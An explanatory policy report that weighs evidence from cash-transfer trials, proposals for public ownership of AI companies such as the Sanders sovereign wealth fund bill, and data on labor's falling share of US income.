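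The large trials have problems too. Los Angeles gave 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, but the researchers lost touch with 55% of their original sample. If people who found jobs were more or less likely than others to answer the last survey, the result could be too high or too low. Corinth and Mayhew advise caution about the pilots as a whole for this reason. The OpenResearch trial deserves the most weight because 96% of its participants answered the final survey and employers' records also covered their earnings.

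Its result is also close to what economists would expect. In the four large trials, a 10% rise in income lowered employment by about 1.8% on average. At that rate, a 40% rise would lower it by about 7%, or four percentage points if 58% of people were employed at the start. Smaller payments should have effects that are harder to detect. Baby's First Years, which paid 400 low-income mothers $333 a month for six years, found no effect on whether they worked.

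### Finland, Kenya and Alaska

In 2017 and 2018, Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their basic unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for work, and they could keep the money if they found a job. The payment therefore barely raised the income of people who stayed unemployed, but it greatly increased the financial gain from taking a job.

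This large increase in the reward for work had little effect on employment, which was essentially unchanged in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about 78 days, six more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Recipients reported greater satisfaction with their lives and less mental strain, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey. Finland's results suggest that removing conditions does not make unemployed people give up on work, but they provide little evidence about the effects of adding $1,000 a month to a family's income.

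In Kenya, the American charity GiveDirectly is paying whole villages, which lets researchers study what happens when recipients' neighbors get money too. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues divided 295 villages at random into four groups. Adults in 44 villages receive about 75 cents a day for twelve years, adults in 80 villages received the same amount for two years, and adults in 71 villages got about $500 at once. The other 100 villages received nothing. After roughly two years of payments, recipients were not working less overall, and many had moved from wage work to running their own small businesses, according to results published in 2023.

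The comparison between the groups complicates the case for monthly cash. People who got the lump sum started more businesses than those who got two years of small payments. So did people who expected twelve years of income, some of whom pooled their payments in savings clubs to get a larger sum sooner. For people who need money to start something, a lump sum or a long guarantee of income can be worth more than a short series of payments. The finding about lump sums applies poorly to American clerks, who are much less likely than Kenyan farmers to lack only $500 to start a business. The finding about long guarantees is more relevant to a permanent UBI.

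Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly all its residents since 1982, from a state fund built on oil money. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment there with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled Alaska before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people working, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff.

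A trial that pays 1,000 people scattered across two states cannot detect this second effect. That makes Alaska's evidence especially valuable, though its dividend is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, or $134 a month, about an eighth of OpenResearch's monthly payment.

### What the trials leave out

No trial has replaced lost wages across a whole economy. OpenResearch added $1,000 a month to households that mostly had earnings, in a country where employers were hiring. After mass displacement, the same payment might be most of a family's income, and recipients who wanted to go back to work might not find jobs. The trial measured how people respond to extra money, so we can't use it to judge how well they would live on the payments alone.

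Two nonprofits, AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched an "AI Dividend" in March 2026 that gives $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who have lost work to AI, according to The Asia Business Daily. The first $300,000 covers 25 of them. The program may show how such workers spend the money, but the group is far too small to measure an effect on employment.

The trials also did not raise their money through the tax that would pay for a national UBI. Recipients in Texas got $1,000 from donors, and nobody there paid more tax as a result. In a national program, taxes on wages would give people another reason to work less, while a tax on AI could raise prices or slow AI adoption. These effects could be larger than any the trials measured, and their size depends on how much the program costs and who ends up paying.

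Small pilots also don't show how a universal program would affect prices. If every tenant in a city with few empty apartments receives $1,000 a month, landlords can raise rents in a way they can't when only a few hundred tenants receive it. Corinth and Mayhew also doubt that results from the pandemic and the years just after it would hold for a permanent national program.

People should respond more strongly to a permanent payment than to a temporary one because it is worth more. Three years of $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, while fifty years of the same payment is worth about $258,000 today at an interest rate of 4%. Someone who would never leave a career for three years of checks might do so for a lifetime of them. However, OpenResearch's recipients spent nearly all the money as it came or used it to work less, rather than spreading it over their whole lives. If they would do the same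 with a permanent payment, the trial's estimates may be closer to the effects of a permanent payment than the difference in value suggests.

### Does the work objection favor shares?

Cash payments can discourage work in two ways. People with more money can afford to work less, which economists call an income effect. A benefit that shrinks as earnings rise also reduces what people gain from each hour of work. If it shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a $15-an-hour job raises a person's income by only $7.50 an hour. A UBI avoids the second problem because people keep the whole payment whatever they earn, but it still has an income effect, and OpenResearch measured one.

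Some of that effect benefits the people who work less. A mother who gives up two hours of night shifts a week, for example, has chosen the time over the pay. But others lose out, because people who earn less pay less tax and employers lose workers they wanted to keep. These losses are greater while jobs are plentiful. If AI has left many people competing for few jobs, an hour that one person gives up may go to someone else who wants it. In the future Roubini describes, with "machines doing all the work", people working less would hardly matter.

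The objection, valid or not, applies to dividends as well. A worker who gets $500 a month from shares has as much reason to work less as one who gets $500 from the government, and keeps the money on the same terms. Alaska's payment is itself a dividend, as are the casino profits that the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians has shared among its adult members since 1997. *The Impacts of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2019) discusses the tribe's payments because researchers linked them to better education. Neither Alaska nor the tribe requires recipients to work.

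Shares might still discourage work somewhat less than cash of the same average value. Dividends are uncertain, so a careful person might keep a job as insurance. Companies also hold back part of their profits, and people are less likely to cut their hours over money they haven't received. A government could reduce the effect on work further by forbidding sales until retirement, but then a clerk who loses a job at 40 couldn't sell the shares to pay the rent.

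## The case for a public fund that owns the shares

A public wealth fund would pay people from AI companies' profits without giving them shares they could sell when short of money. The state could instead spend the money on services such as health care. Supporters also want the fund to hold the shareholder votes, because one owner with a large stake can influence a company in a way that millions of people with a few shares each cannot.

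The idea is older than AI. From the 1930s onward James Meade, a British economist who later won a Nobel prize, proposed that the state should own a large part of the country's capital and use the returns to pay everyone an equal "social dividend". Meade wanted the state to collect the income from companies and leave private managers to run them. He thought Britain's postwar nationalizations had done the reverse. The government took over the running of coal mines and railways, but it compensated the former owners with bonds, so much of the income still went to them as interest.

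The American plans for AI companies differ on both of Meade's points: whether the government should pay the current owners, and whether it should control what it owns.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. Each company it covers would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and its existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The Treasury would also get half of every class of share. If a founder controls a company through shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would receive as many of those shares as all the existing holders combined.

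The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, the chips and other equipment used in them, advanced robots, or large AI models. It would cover Nvidia and many lesser-known suppliers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Alphabet, for example, would have to decide whether its search engine is part of its AI business, since AI now writes many of the answers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would seize property and bar AI companies from joint ventures with companies in other industries.

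Companies would pay this tax again whenever they issued more shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose the fund owns half of an AI company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. It would have to give the fund one free share for every share it sold.

| | Before | After raising $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
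| New investors | none | $10 billion |
| Earlier private shareholders | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion |

Raising $10 billion costs the earlier private shareholders $5 billion, so they would agree only if they expected the new money to earn a very high return. Otherwise the company would borrow or go without the money. Without this rule, the fund's stake would fall to about 45% but would still be worth $50 billion. The rule therefore protects the public's voting power, at a high cost to an industry that constantly needs new capital. It also covers shares that companies give employees as pay.

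### Who would vote, and who would get the money

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the public's votes and choose as many directors as its shares allowed. The president would appoint the members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. No more than four could belong to one party. But the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would also pick the candidates from outside the party. For five of the seven seats, the leaders would have to consult a committee's senior members from both parties.

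The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The goals will often conflict, and the bill does not rank them. For example, the commission might oppose a product that replaces clerks if it put workers first, but approve it if it put solvency first.

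According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the fund would pay an annual dividend of 5%, or more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people.

However, the bill's text does not make this payment automatic. It authorizes Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, after costs, on direct payments or on needs such as health care, education and housing. Congress could therefore spend all of that money on services and make no direct payments.

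Payments to the public would also depend on dividends, because the bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell shares. The commission could still sell some shares for other reasons. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The commission could press them to pay more, but they would then have less to invest.

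Sanders' office also states that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But the public would own half the shares, so it would bear half of any fall in their value, and a smaller yearly check would hurt households that had come to rely on it.

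### The argument for taxing shares instead of profits

Sanders took the tax from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a law review article in which two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares or other ownership interests. They argue that a tax on profits arrives too late, because technology companies often lose money for years while they build a dominant position. A government that already holds shares has a claim on all the profits that come later.

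A tax in shares also reaches foreign investors. Washington cannot easily tax the wealth of a Saudi state fund that has invested in an American AI company, but when the company issues new shares to the Treasury, the fund's stake shrinks along with every other existing shareholder's. The company needs no cash to pay the tax, and nobody has to value the company first, because half the shares represent half the company at any valuation.

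The proposal's moral argument is that AI companies trained their models on the whole public's writing, art and conversations, mostly without permission, and that lawsuits will compensate few of the people affected, whereas shared ownership would compensate everyone. This argument justifies public ownership of companies that train models more strongly than public ownership of a company that makes network cables. It also doesn't explain why only Americans should be paid, when a Kenyan journalist's articles may have been used to train the same models.

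Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered giving the shares directly to citizens, as Bridgewater would. They saw two advantages: people would notice the benefit, and they would be compensated directly. But this would scatter the votes among millions of people, and the public would lose the influence that the professors most wanted it to have. This is their deepest disagreement with Bridgewater, whose plan is meant to give politicians less power over the benefits.

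The article is less convincing on investment. The professors think the rewards from AI are probably large enough for investment to survive the tax, though they concede that any forecast is speculative. They left the tax rate open and did not envisage the government taking a controlling stake. Even if investors would accept losing 5% or 10% of a company, that is little evidence that they would accept losing half.

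Bearer-Friend and Polcz have since defended the 50% rate in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, where they suggest that a fund with a stake that large could regularly sell shares to raise money without weakening its influence. In their earlier article, they ruled out trading the shares and proposed borrowing against them. The earlier position fits their aims better, because each sale gives up votes. If the fund sold 4% of its holding every year to top up a 1% dividend, its stake would fall from 50% to about 33% in ten years. Borrowing would keep the votes, but the fund would have to pay interest.

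The professors expect AI companies' owners to challenge the tax in court as an unconstitutional taking of property. They support the tax by citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. If the owners won, the government would owe them fair market value for the shares, and Sanders' tax would become a very expensive version of the share purchases Bridgewater proposes.

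### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's offer

President Trump has suggested that companies could hand over shares by agreement. According to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces' of Major AI*, he told reporters in June 2026 about concepts in which "pieces could be given to the American public", making people partners in the companies. Asked whether the public might receive dividends, he said he was considering it.

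The Trump administration already owns shares in other businesses, including about 10% of Intel. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* also lists IBM and several quantum computing and minerals companies. But owning shares is different from having a fund that pays the public. Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in 2025, but The Center Square reported in June 2026 that the fund did not yet exist.

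In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had proposed a fund that would invest in "diversified, long-term assets", as quoted by Futurism, including AI companies and the many other businesses that use AI. The fund might pay its returns directly to citizens. If most of the gains go to companies that use AI, this is a better hedge than Sanders' or Bridgewater's plan. The paper left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out together, and it describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

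By July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI labs would give similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares could go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, or into some other vehicle. If they went into Trump accounts, the plan would come close to direct ownership, at least for children.

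The Next Web (2026) valued a 5% stake in OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that value each year, each person would get roughly $6 a year. Even if several other labs joined, the checks would be small until the companies had grown many times over.

It is also unclear how voluntary such gifts would be. AI companies depend on the federal government for permits, contracts and favorable rules, and NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* points out that resisting Trump could force them into a confrontation they would rather avoid. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about donating shares.

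None of these plans was close to becoming law when the press last reported on them. In July, according to Axios, the OpenAI talks were "very preliminary". Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in June. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

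*An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) nevertheless claims that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". There is some agreement on the broad idea, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also wants a 50% stake. But OpenAI's 5% gift and Sanders' 50% tax have little in common. The bill's findings overstate the agreement further by naming Elon Musk as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, based on a post that called for federal checks.

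### Taking shares, accepting them or buying them

| | Bridgewater | Sanders' bill | Trump and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the public gets shares | Government buys them with money from a tax on AI use | Companies issue them as a tax | Companies donate them |
| Who holds them | Individual citizens | A fund in the Treasury | Undecided, perhaps a fund or children's accounts |
| Who votes | Press accounts don't specify | A seven-member commission | Undecided |
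| Who decides on payouts | Company directors | Congress, up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Undecided |

The first row matters most to current shareholders. Suppose a teachers' pension fund owns 1% of an AI company worth $100 billion, a $1 billion stake. Under Sanders' bill, the company doubles its number of shares, leaving the fund with 0.5%, worth $500 million. If the government instead buys half the company at the market price, the fund either sells its shares for $1 billion or keeps shares of the same value. The $50 billion purchase price comes from whoever ends up paying the tax on AI use, which could include the fund if the tax cuts into profits.

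A tax paid in stock takes money from whoever owns the shares when investors start to expect the tax. People who buy later lose nothing, because the price has already fallen. The richest 1% of Americans own about half of the shares held by US households, so they would bear much of the loss, as Sanders intends. Foreign investors, AI company employees and savers with index funds would also lose money.

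This holds only if investors believe the government will take shares just once. *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, a Windfall Trust newsletter on the economics of AI, warns that a government that has taken shares once might do it again, and that investors might leave before it does. Investors have particular reason to worry about the Sanders bill, because a start-up would lose half its equity as soon as its AI revenue passed $200 million. The bill has rules to stop existing companies from escaping by moving their headquarters abroad, but these would do little to stop founders from starting new companies in London or Singapore.

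In return for these risks, the public would get a much larger stake much sooner. Sanders estimates that half the companies are worth $7 trillion, which puts their total value at $14 trillion. If Bridgewater's tax raised $600 billion and the government spent it all on shares in these companies at that valuation, the public would own about 4% of them. A donated stake costs taxpayers nothing and needs no new tax, but the companies decide how much to give and may expect something in exchange.

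### A regulator that owns what it regulates

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders' proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Bearer-Friend and Polcz reject the comparison to nationalization. They distinguish a partial stake from the government's takeovers of the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors during the financial crisis, and point out that public pension funds already own shares throughout the economy.

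This is a fair answer for a small stake, but a pension fund usually owns a few percent of a company and has no special right to put social goals ahead of profit. At 50%, the government could block any decision that needs a majority of votes. It would also usually win contested votes, because some other shareholders would not vote. Sacks' word describes the Sanders bill much better than it describes a 5% gift.

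Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg attacked the president's version, saying it would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell*). Private deals between a president and individual companies also invite favoritism. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, a decision to delay an Anthropic model could raise the value of the government's shares. Axios similarly argued that officials with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of its models.

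Supporters of a tax paid in stock share this worry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe voluntary deals as "AI companies bribing Trump to stall regulation" and expect companies to offer shares without votes, on terms the public might never see. They argue that a law that takes the same percentage from every large AI company gives officials no reason to favor one over another. They also think such a law would suit the companies better than depending on a president's goodwill, and cite the federal orders that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

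A uniform stake removes the temptation to favor one lab over another, but it gives the government a larger interest in the whole industry's profits. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an investing government would be "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public, according to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders' fund would lose $700 billion, and a full 5% payout would fall by about $100 per person. Members of Congress who voted for the rule would have to explain that to voters. If the government instead held only a 5% stake in OpenAI, it would lose about $4 billion, a small sum relative to the federal budget.

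The government already has a stake in companies' profits, because it collects 21% of their taxable profits. If it also owned half the shares, it would have a claim on about 60% of profits before tax.

The bill's main protection is its commission, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare to the Federal Reserve. Commissioners could not own AI shares, could not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years afterwards. They would have to publish their votes at least every three months. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they would also have a legal duty to promote public safety. These rules should make it harder for companies to buy the commissioners' support. The rules would do less to stop companies from buying support in Congress, which would write the laws on AI and decide how to spend the dividends.

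A different conflict of interest would hurt competition. *An End to AI Competition*, from the center-right American Action Forum, raises the problem that the same seven commissioners would vote the public's shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but even without coordinating them, commissioners could see that a price war between two labs would shrink the fund and that the fund has an interest in avoiding one.

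Using the fund's votes to slow a dangerous product could also reduce dividends. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that public funds with several goals often earn less than private ones, but think influence over AI companies is worth the lower returns. A household that mainly wants help with the rent might instead prefer Meade's arrangement, in which the state collects the income and leaves managers to run the companies. The government would still profit from the industry it regulates, however.

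## Whether income is moving from workers to the owners of AI companies

Every plan for public ownership of AI companies assumes that AI will shift income from workers to owners, and so does much of the case for a UBI. The labor share, which is the portion of business output that goes to workers, was 52.8% in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But most of the decline came before businesses used tools like ChatGPT, and the latest drop was due more to rising prices than to faster production.

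### A record low and its arithmetic

Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the bureau's series falling from a high of 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9% for early 2000. At least half of the fall since 1960 therefore came in the decade or so after 2000, long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

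Reuters put the latest low down to a "productivity boom" in which output was growing faster than wages, in *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026). The bureau's own figures suggest something else, because the labor share also depends on prices:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output).

So it also falls if companies raise prices faster than wages. The table uses the bureau's figures for all businesses, including farms. The last column is calculated from the other three.

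| | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Price of output | Labor share, relative to its own level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +4.5% | +2.2% | +2.4% | −0.1% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | −3.2% |

Output per hour grew at almost the same rate in both periods, about its average since 1947. The main difference was that prices rose faster in the second period. If they had risen by 2.4% again, the labor share would have fallen by about half a percentage point instead of 1.7 points. Workers' pay also rose more slowly than consumer prices, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

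Income still shifted from labor to capital. Profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose 17.8% over the year. But companies can widen their margins in an inflationary year without automating anything, and some of the shift could reverse if prices stabilize and workers win raises to catch up.

The third-quarter figures seem to fit Reuters' account better. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, while the labor cost of each unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unless businesses' prices fell at least as fast, the labor share fell again. But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the bureau often revises its estimates. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a labor share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which the bureau later lowered to 53.7%.

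### What counts as pay

A second official measure, employees' wages and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is even lower. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, but leaves out self-employed people's earnings. The bureau's measure covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of GDP, and includes an estimate for the self-employed.

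The bureau's estimate of self-employed people's labor income is crude because it assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If employees average $50 an hour, a plumber who works 2,000 hours for himself has $100,000 of labor income in the statistics. The rest of what his business made counts as income from capital, such as his van and tools. That is minus $20,000 if the business made $80,000, and $200,000 if it made $300,000. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that about a third of the fall in the published labor share up to then came from how statisticians estimated the labor income of the self-employed.

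Depreciation, the yearly loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, can also make the labor share misleading. Suppose a country produces 100, pays 58 in wages and spends 15 replacing worn-out equipment. Its labor share is 58%, but workers get 68% of the 85 left after depreciation. Now suppose the country invests heavily in AI chips that last a few years. Output stays at 100, wages fall to 55 and depreciation rises to 20. The labor share drops by three points, yet workers get about 69% of what is left after depreciation. Owners' income rises from 42 to 45, but the whole increase goes to replacing chips.

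*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further and denies that automation has moved any income to capital. It attributes the rise in non-labor income that matches labor's decline to housing and self-employment, and finds no increase in the share going to machines, software and other productive capital. This is a good objection to the 49.6% figure, which counts rent and self-employment income as non-labor income. It is much weaker against the 52.8% figure, because the bureau's measure excludes owner-occupied housing and includes pay for the self-employed, yet still shows a fall in labor's share.

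### Explanations older than AI

Economists had several explanations for the decline in labor's share of income before AI became one of them. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued that companies replaced labor with computers and machines as these became cheaper. Elsby and his colleagues pointed to offshoring, which moved the most labor-intensive work abroad. David Autor and four co-authors blamed "superstar" firms, which have taken customers from rivals that spend more of their revenue on wages. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers thought the weakening of unions and of workers' bargaining power explained more than any of these.

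These explanations matter for policy because most of them don't involve AI companies. If superstar retailers and weak unions caused the decline, a stake in OpenAI wouldn't compensate workers for it, while a stake in all large companies might. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, finds that the return on capital outside finance shifted higher from the years before the pandemic to the years after it. This is better evidence of a real change than the labor share alone, because it doesn't require estimating how much of the income of self-employed people, such as plumbers, is pay for their labor. But few companies were using AI for much of their work when the shift happened.

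### The missing white-collar jobs

The effect of AI should show up in jobs before it shows up in national income. In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and consider AI a possible cause.

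The two figures imply that at least 800,000 of the missing jobs never existed but would have been added if the old trend had continued. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the trend was a sensible forecast. Companies hired office staff very fast in 2021 and 2022, and then the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, so some slowdown was likely even without AI. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release.

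Companies' decisions not to hire are also hard to see in the usual statistics. New graduates who can't find a first job generally don't qualify for unemployment benefits, so weekly claims can be very low, as International Business Times reported in early December, while graduates' prospects get worse.

Remote work, rather than AI, could plausibly explain why companies hire fewer beginners. Junior staff learn by sitting near people who know the job, so a company whose senior staff work from home may prefer to hire someone who needs no teaching. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company and found that those who sat near their teammates got more comments on their code, an advantage that mostly disappeared when the offices closed. Giving this help reduced the senior engineers' own output.

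The effects of AI and remote work on beginners' jobs are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can partly do. A useful test would compare beginners in remote jobs that AI does badly with beginners in office jobs that AI does well. The answer affects who should pay. If AI took a junior analyst's job, some of the lost salary went to AI suppliers and their customers. If remote work did, the salary probably went to an experienced analyst, and a tax on AI would collect from the wrong people.

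### Bridgewater's own reading in June

Two months before Bridgewater called for immediate action, Jensen judged the risk of worsening labor displacement in 2026 "modest" in the firm's *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*. Fewer than 20% of American companies had used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks, according to a Census Bureau survey. More than 90% of those companies saw no effect on their employment over six months, and among the rest, more had added staff than cut it. By December, about a quarter of American companies were using AI, Fortune reported.

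The firm also estimated that the fifth of sectors most vulnerable to AI held only about 15% of American jobs. Bridgewater ranked sectors by how far AI threatens their revenue, which has little to do with how many of their workers it could replace, so the figure is not a forecast that 15% of workers are at risk. An insurer could be safe from AI competitors and still cut half its claims clerks, who would count among the other 85%. Conversely, a translation agency could lose its customers to a chatbot without ever using one itself.

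The Burning Glass figures point to a weakness in the survey. A company that decides not to replace two retiring bookkeepers may well answer that AI has had no effect on employment. Most companies are also small, so a survey that counts every company equally can miss a large cut at a bank with 200,000 staff.

Jensen's reasons for expecting little displacement were mostly temporary. Computing power was scarce, which made AI expensive and unreliable to use, and sales were growing in more than 80% of sectors, so few companies were under pressure to cut costs. The June research covered the rest of the year, while Jensen and Bar Dea's August paper looked further ahead, so both could be right. But Bridgewater's own measurements hadn't found much damage to workers yet, so its argument for public shareholding depended on what it expected AI to do to them.

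### Four possible futures

Since nobody knows how much income will move, Dynan and colleagues estimated how four possible outcomes would affect incomes and the federal budget over thirty years. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labor and capital, will grow 1.1% a year in most of the business sector. In that projection, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%.

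| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | GDP after 30 years | Jobs | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | +16% | No loss | Everyone, in proportion to income | Lower by 39% of GDP |
| Top earners gain | 0.5 points | +16% | No loss | Richest fifth, through both work and capital | Lower by 49% of GDP |
| Jobs churn | 0.5 points | +16% | Unemployment up 1 point, participation in the labor force down 1 point | Richest fifth, through both work and capital | Lower by about 49% of GDP |
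| Capital wins | 1 point | +35% | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | Lower by 49% of GDP |

The labor share of income falls in only one of these scenarios. In those where top earners gain, inequality gets much worse but the labor share stays the same, because surgeons and AI engineers do as well as shareholders. Shares in AI companies would give the public part of the profits but none of those salaries, while a cash payment funded by an income tax would draw on both.

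Job churn is serious even without a fall in the labor share. About 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any given time, compared with the 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs the country lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that many of those workers never recovered, and that their communities regained employment mainly by attracting new workers.

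When capital wins, the labor and capital shares of income "nearly reverse". For example, if workers start with 60 of every 100 units of income, and total income grows by 35 that all goes to capital, workers end up with 60 out of 135, or 44%. Living standards stay about the same for people who keep their jobs, apart from somewhat better public services, and presumably fall for everyone who loses their job.

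The Treasury gains no more from this boom than it would from a boom half as large. By the paper's estimate, the richest fifth would pay about 15% on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on their total income. If the same growth had come through both wages and profits, federal debt would have fallen by 94% of GDP.

Dynan and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios or model the possibility that AI changes very little. Their examples of policies useful in several scenarios are a small program to help displaced workers and modest public purchases of shares through a fund. The government could expand both quickly if the worse scenarios arrive. Waiting for certainty is particularly risky if income is moving to the owners of capital, because they may by then be powerful enough to block a response.

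Another proposal is for Congress to decide now that share purchases will start automatically once capital's share of income passes a certain level. This could easily go wrong. A trigger set at a labor share of 53% would have gone off in the second quarter of 2026, largely because prices had jumped. Using an average over several years would be safer, but purchases would start later.

### Why tax revenue is a poor test

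ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) calculates that, starting from 57%, labor's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before federal tax revenue declined. The share has fallen by an average of about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%.

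ITIF started with revenue of about $4.7 trillion and assumed the economy would keep growing at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, which would lift revenue to about $4.9 trillion a year later. It then lowered the labor share one percentage point at a time, subtracting a 17% tax on the lost labor income, and the $200 billion gain was gone after five steps.

In one respect, this calculation favors the view of people who are worried. The lost wages must become someone's profit, but the calculation includes no extra tax revenue from that profit.

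ITIF's other assumptions favor the skeptics. It assumes growth of 4% a year, about twice the economy's growth after inflation, so roughly half of the cushion is higher prices, which also raise the government's costs. It also uses last year's revenue in dollars as the benchmark, and a government that wants to keep pace with a growing economy would fall behind much sooner. With GDP of $33 trillion and ITIF's assumption of no extra tax from capital, a five-point fall in the labor share would leave revenue about $280 billion a year lower than if the share had stayed stable. The 57% comes from a different data series than the bureau's 52.8%, so the gap between them doesn't show that the share has already fallen by four points.

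Tax revenue can hold up even as workers' share of income falls sharply. In the scenario where capital gains at labor's expense, labor's share would fall from 57% to about 42% over thirty years, or half a point a year, which is five times the historical average. Because the drop would never approach five points in a single year, it would not trigger ITIF's warning, even though owners would end up with about 58% of all income.

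It argues that history is evidence against that outcome, because displaced workers have always found other work, new technologies have always created some of that work, and the labor share in its series mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. It also estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. The seventy-year record deserves weight, but it doesn't include a machine that could also do most of the new jobs.

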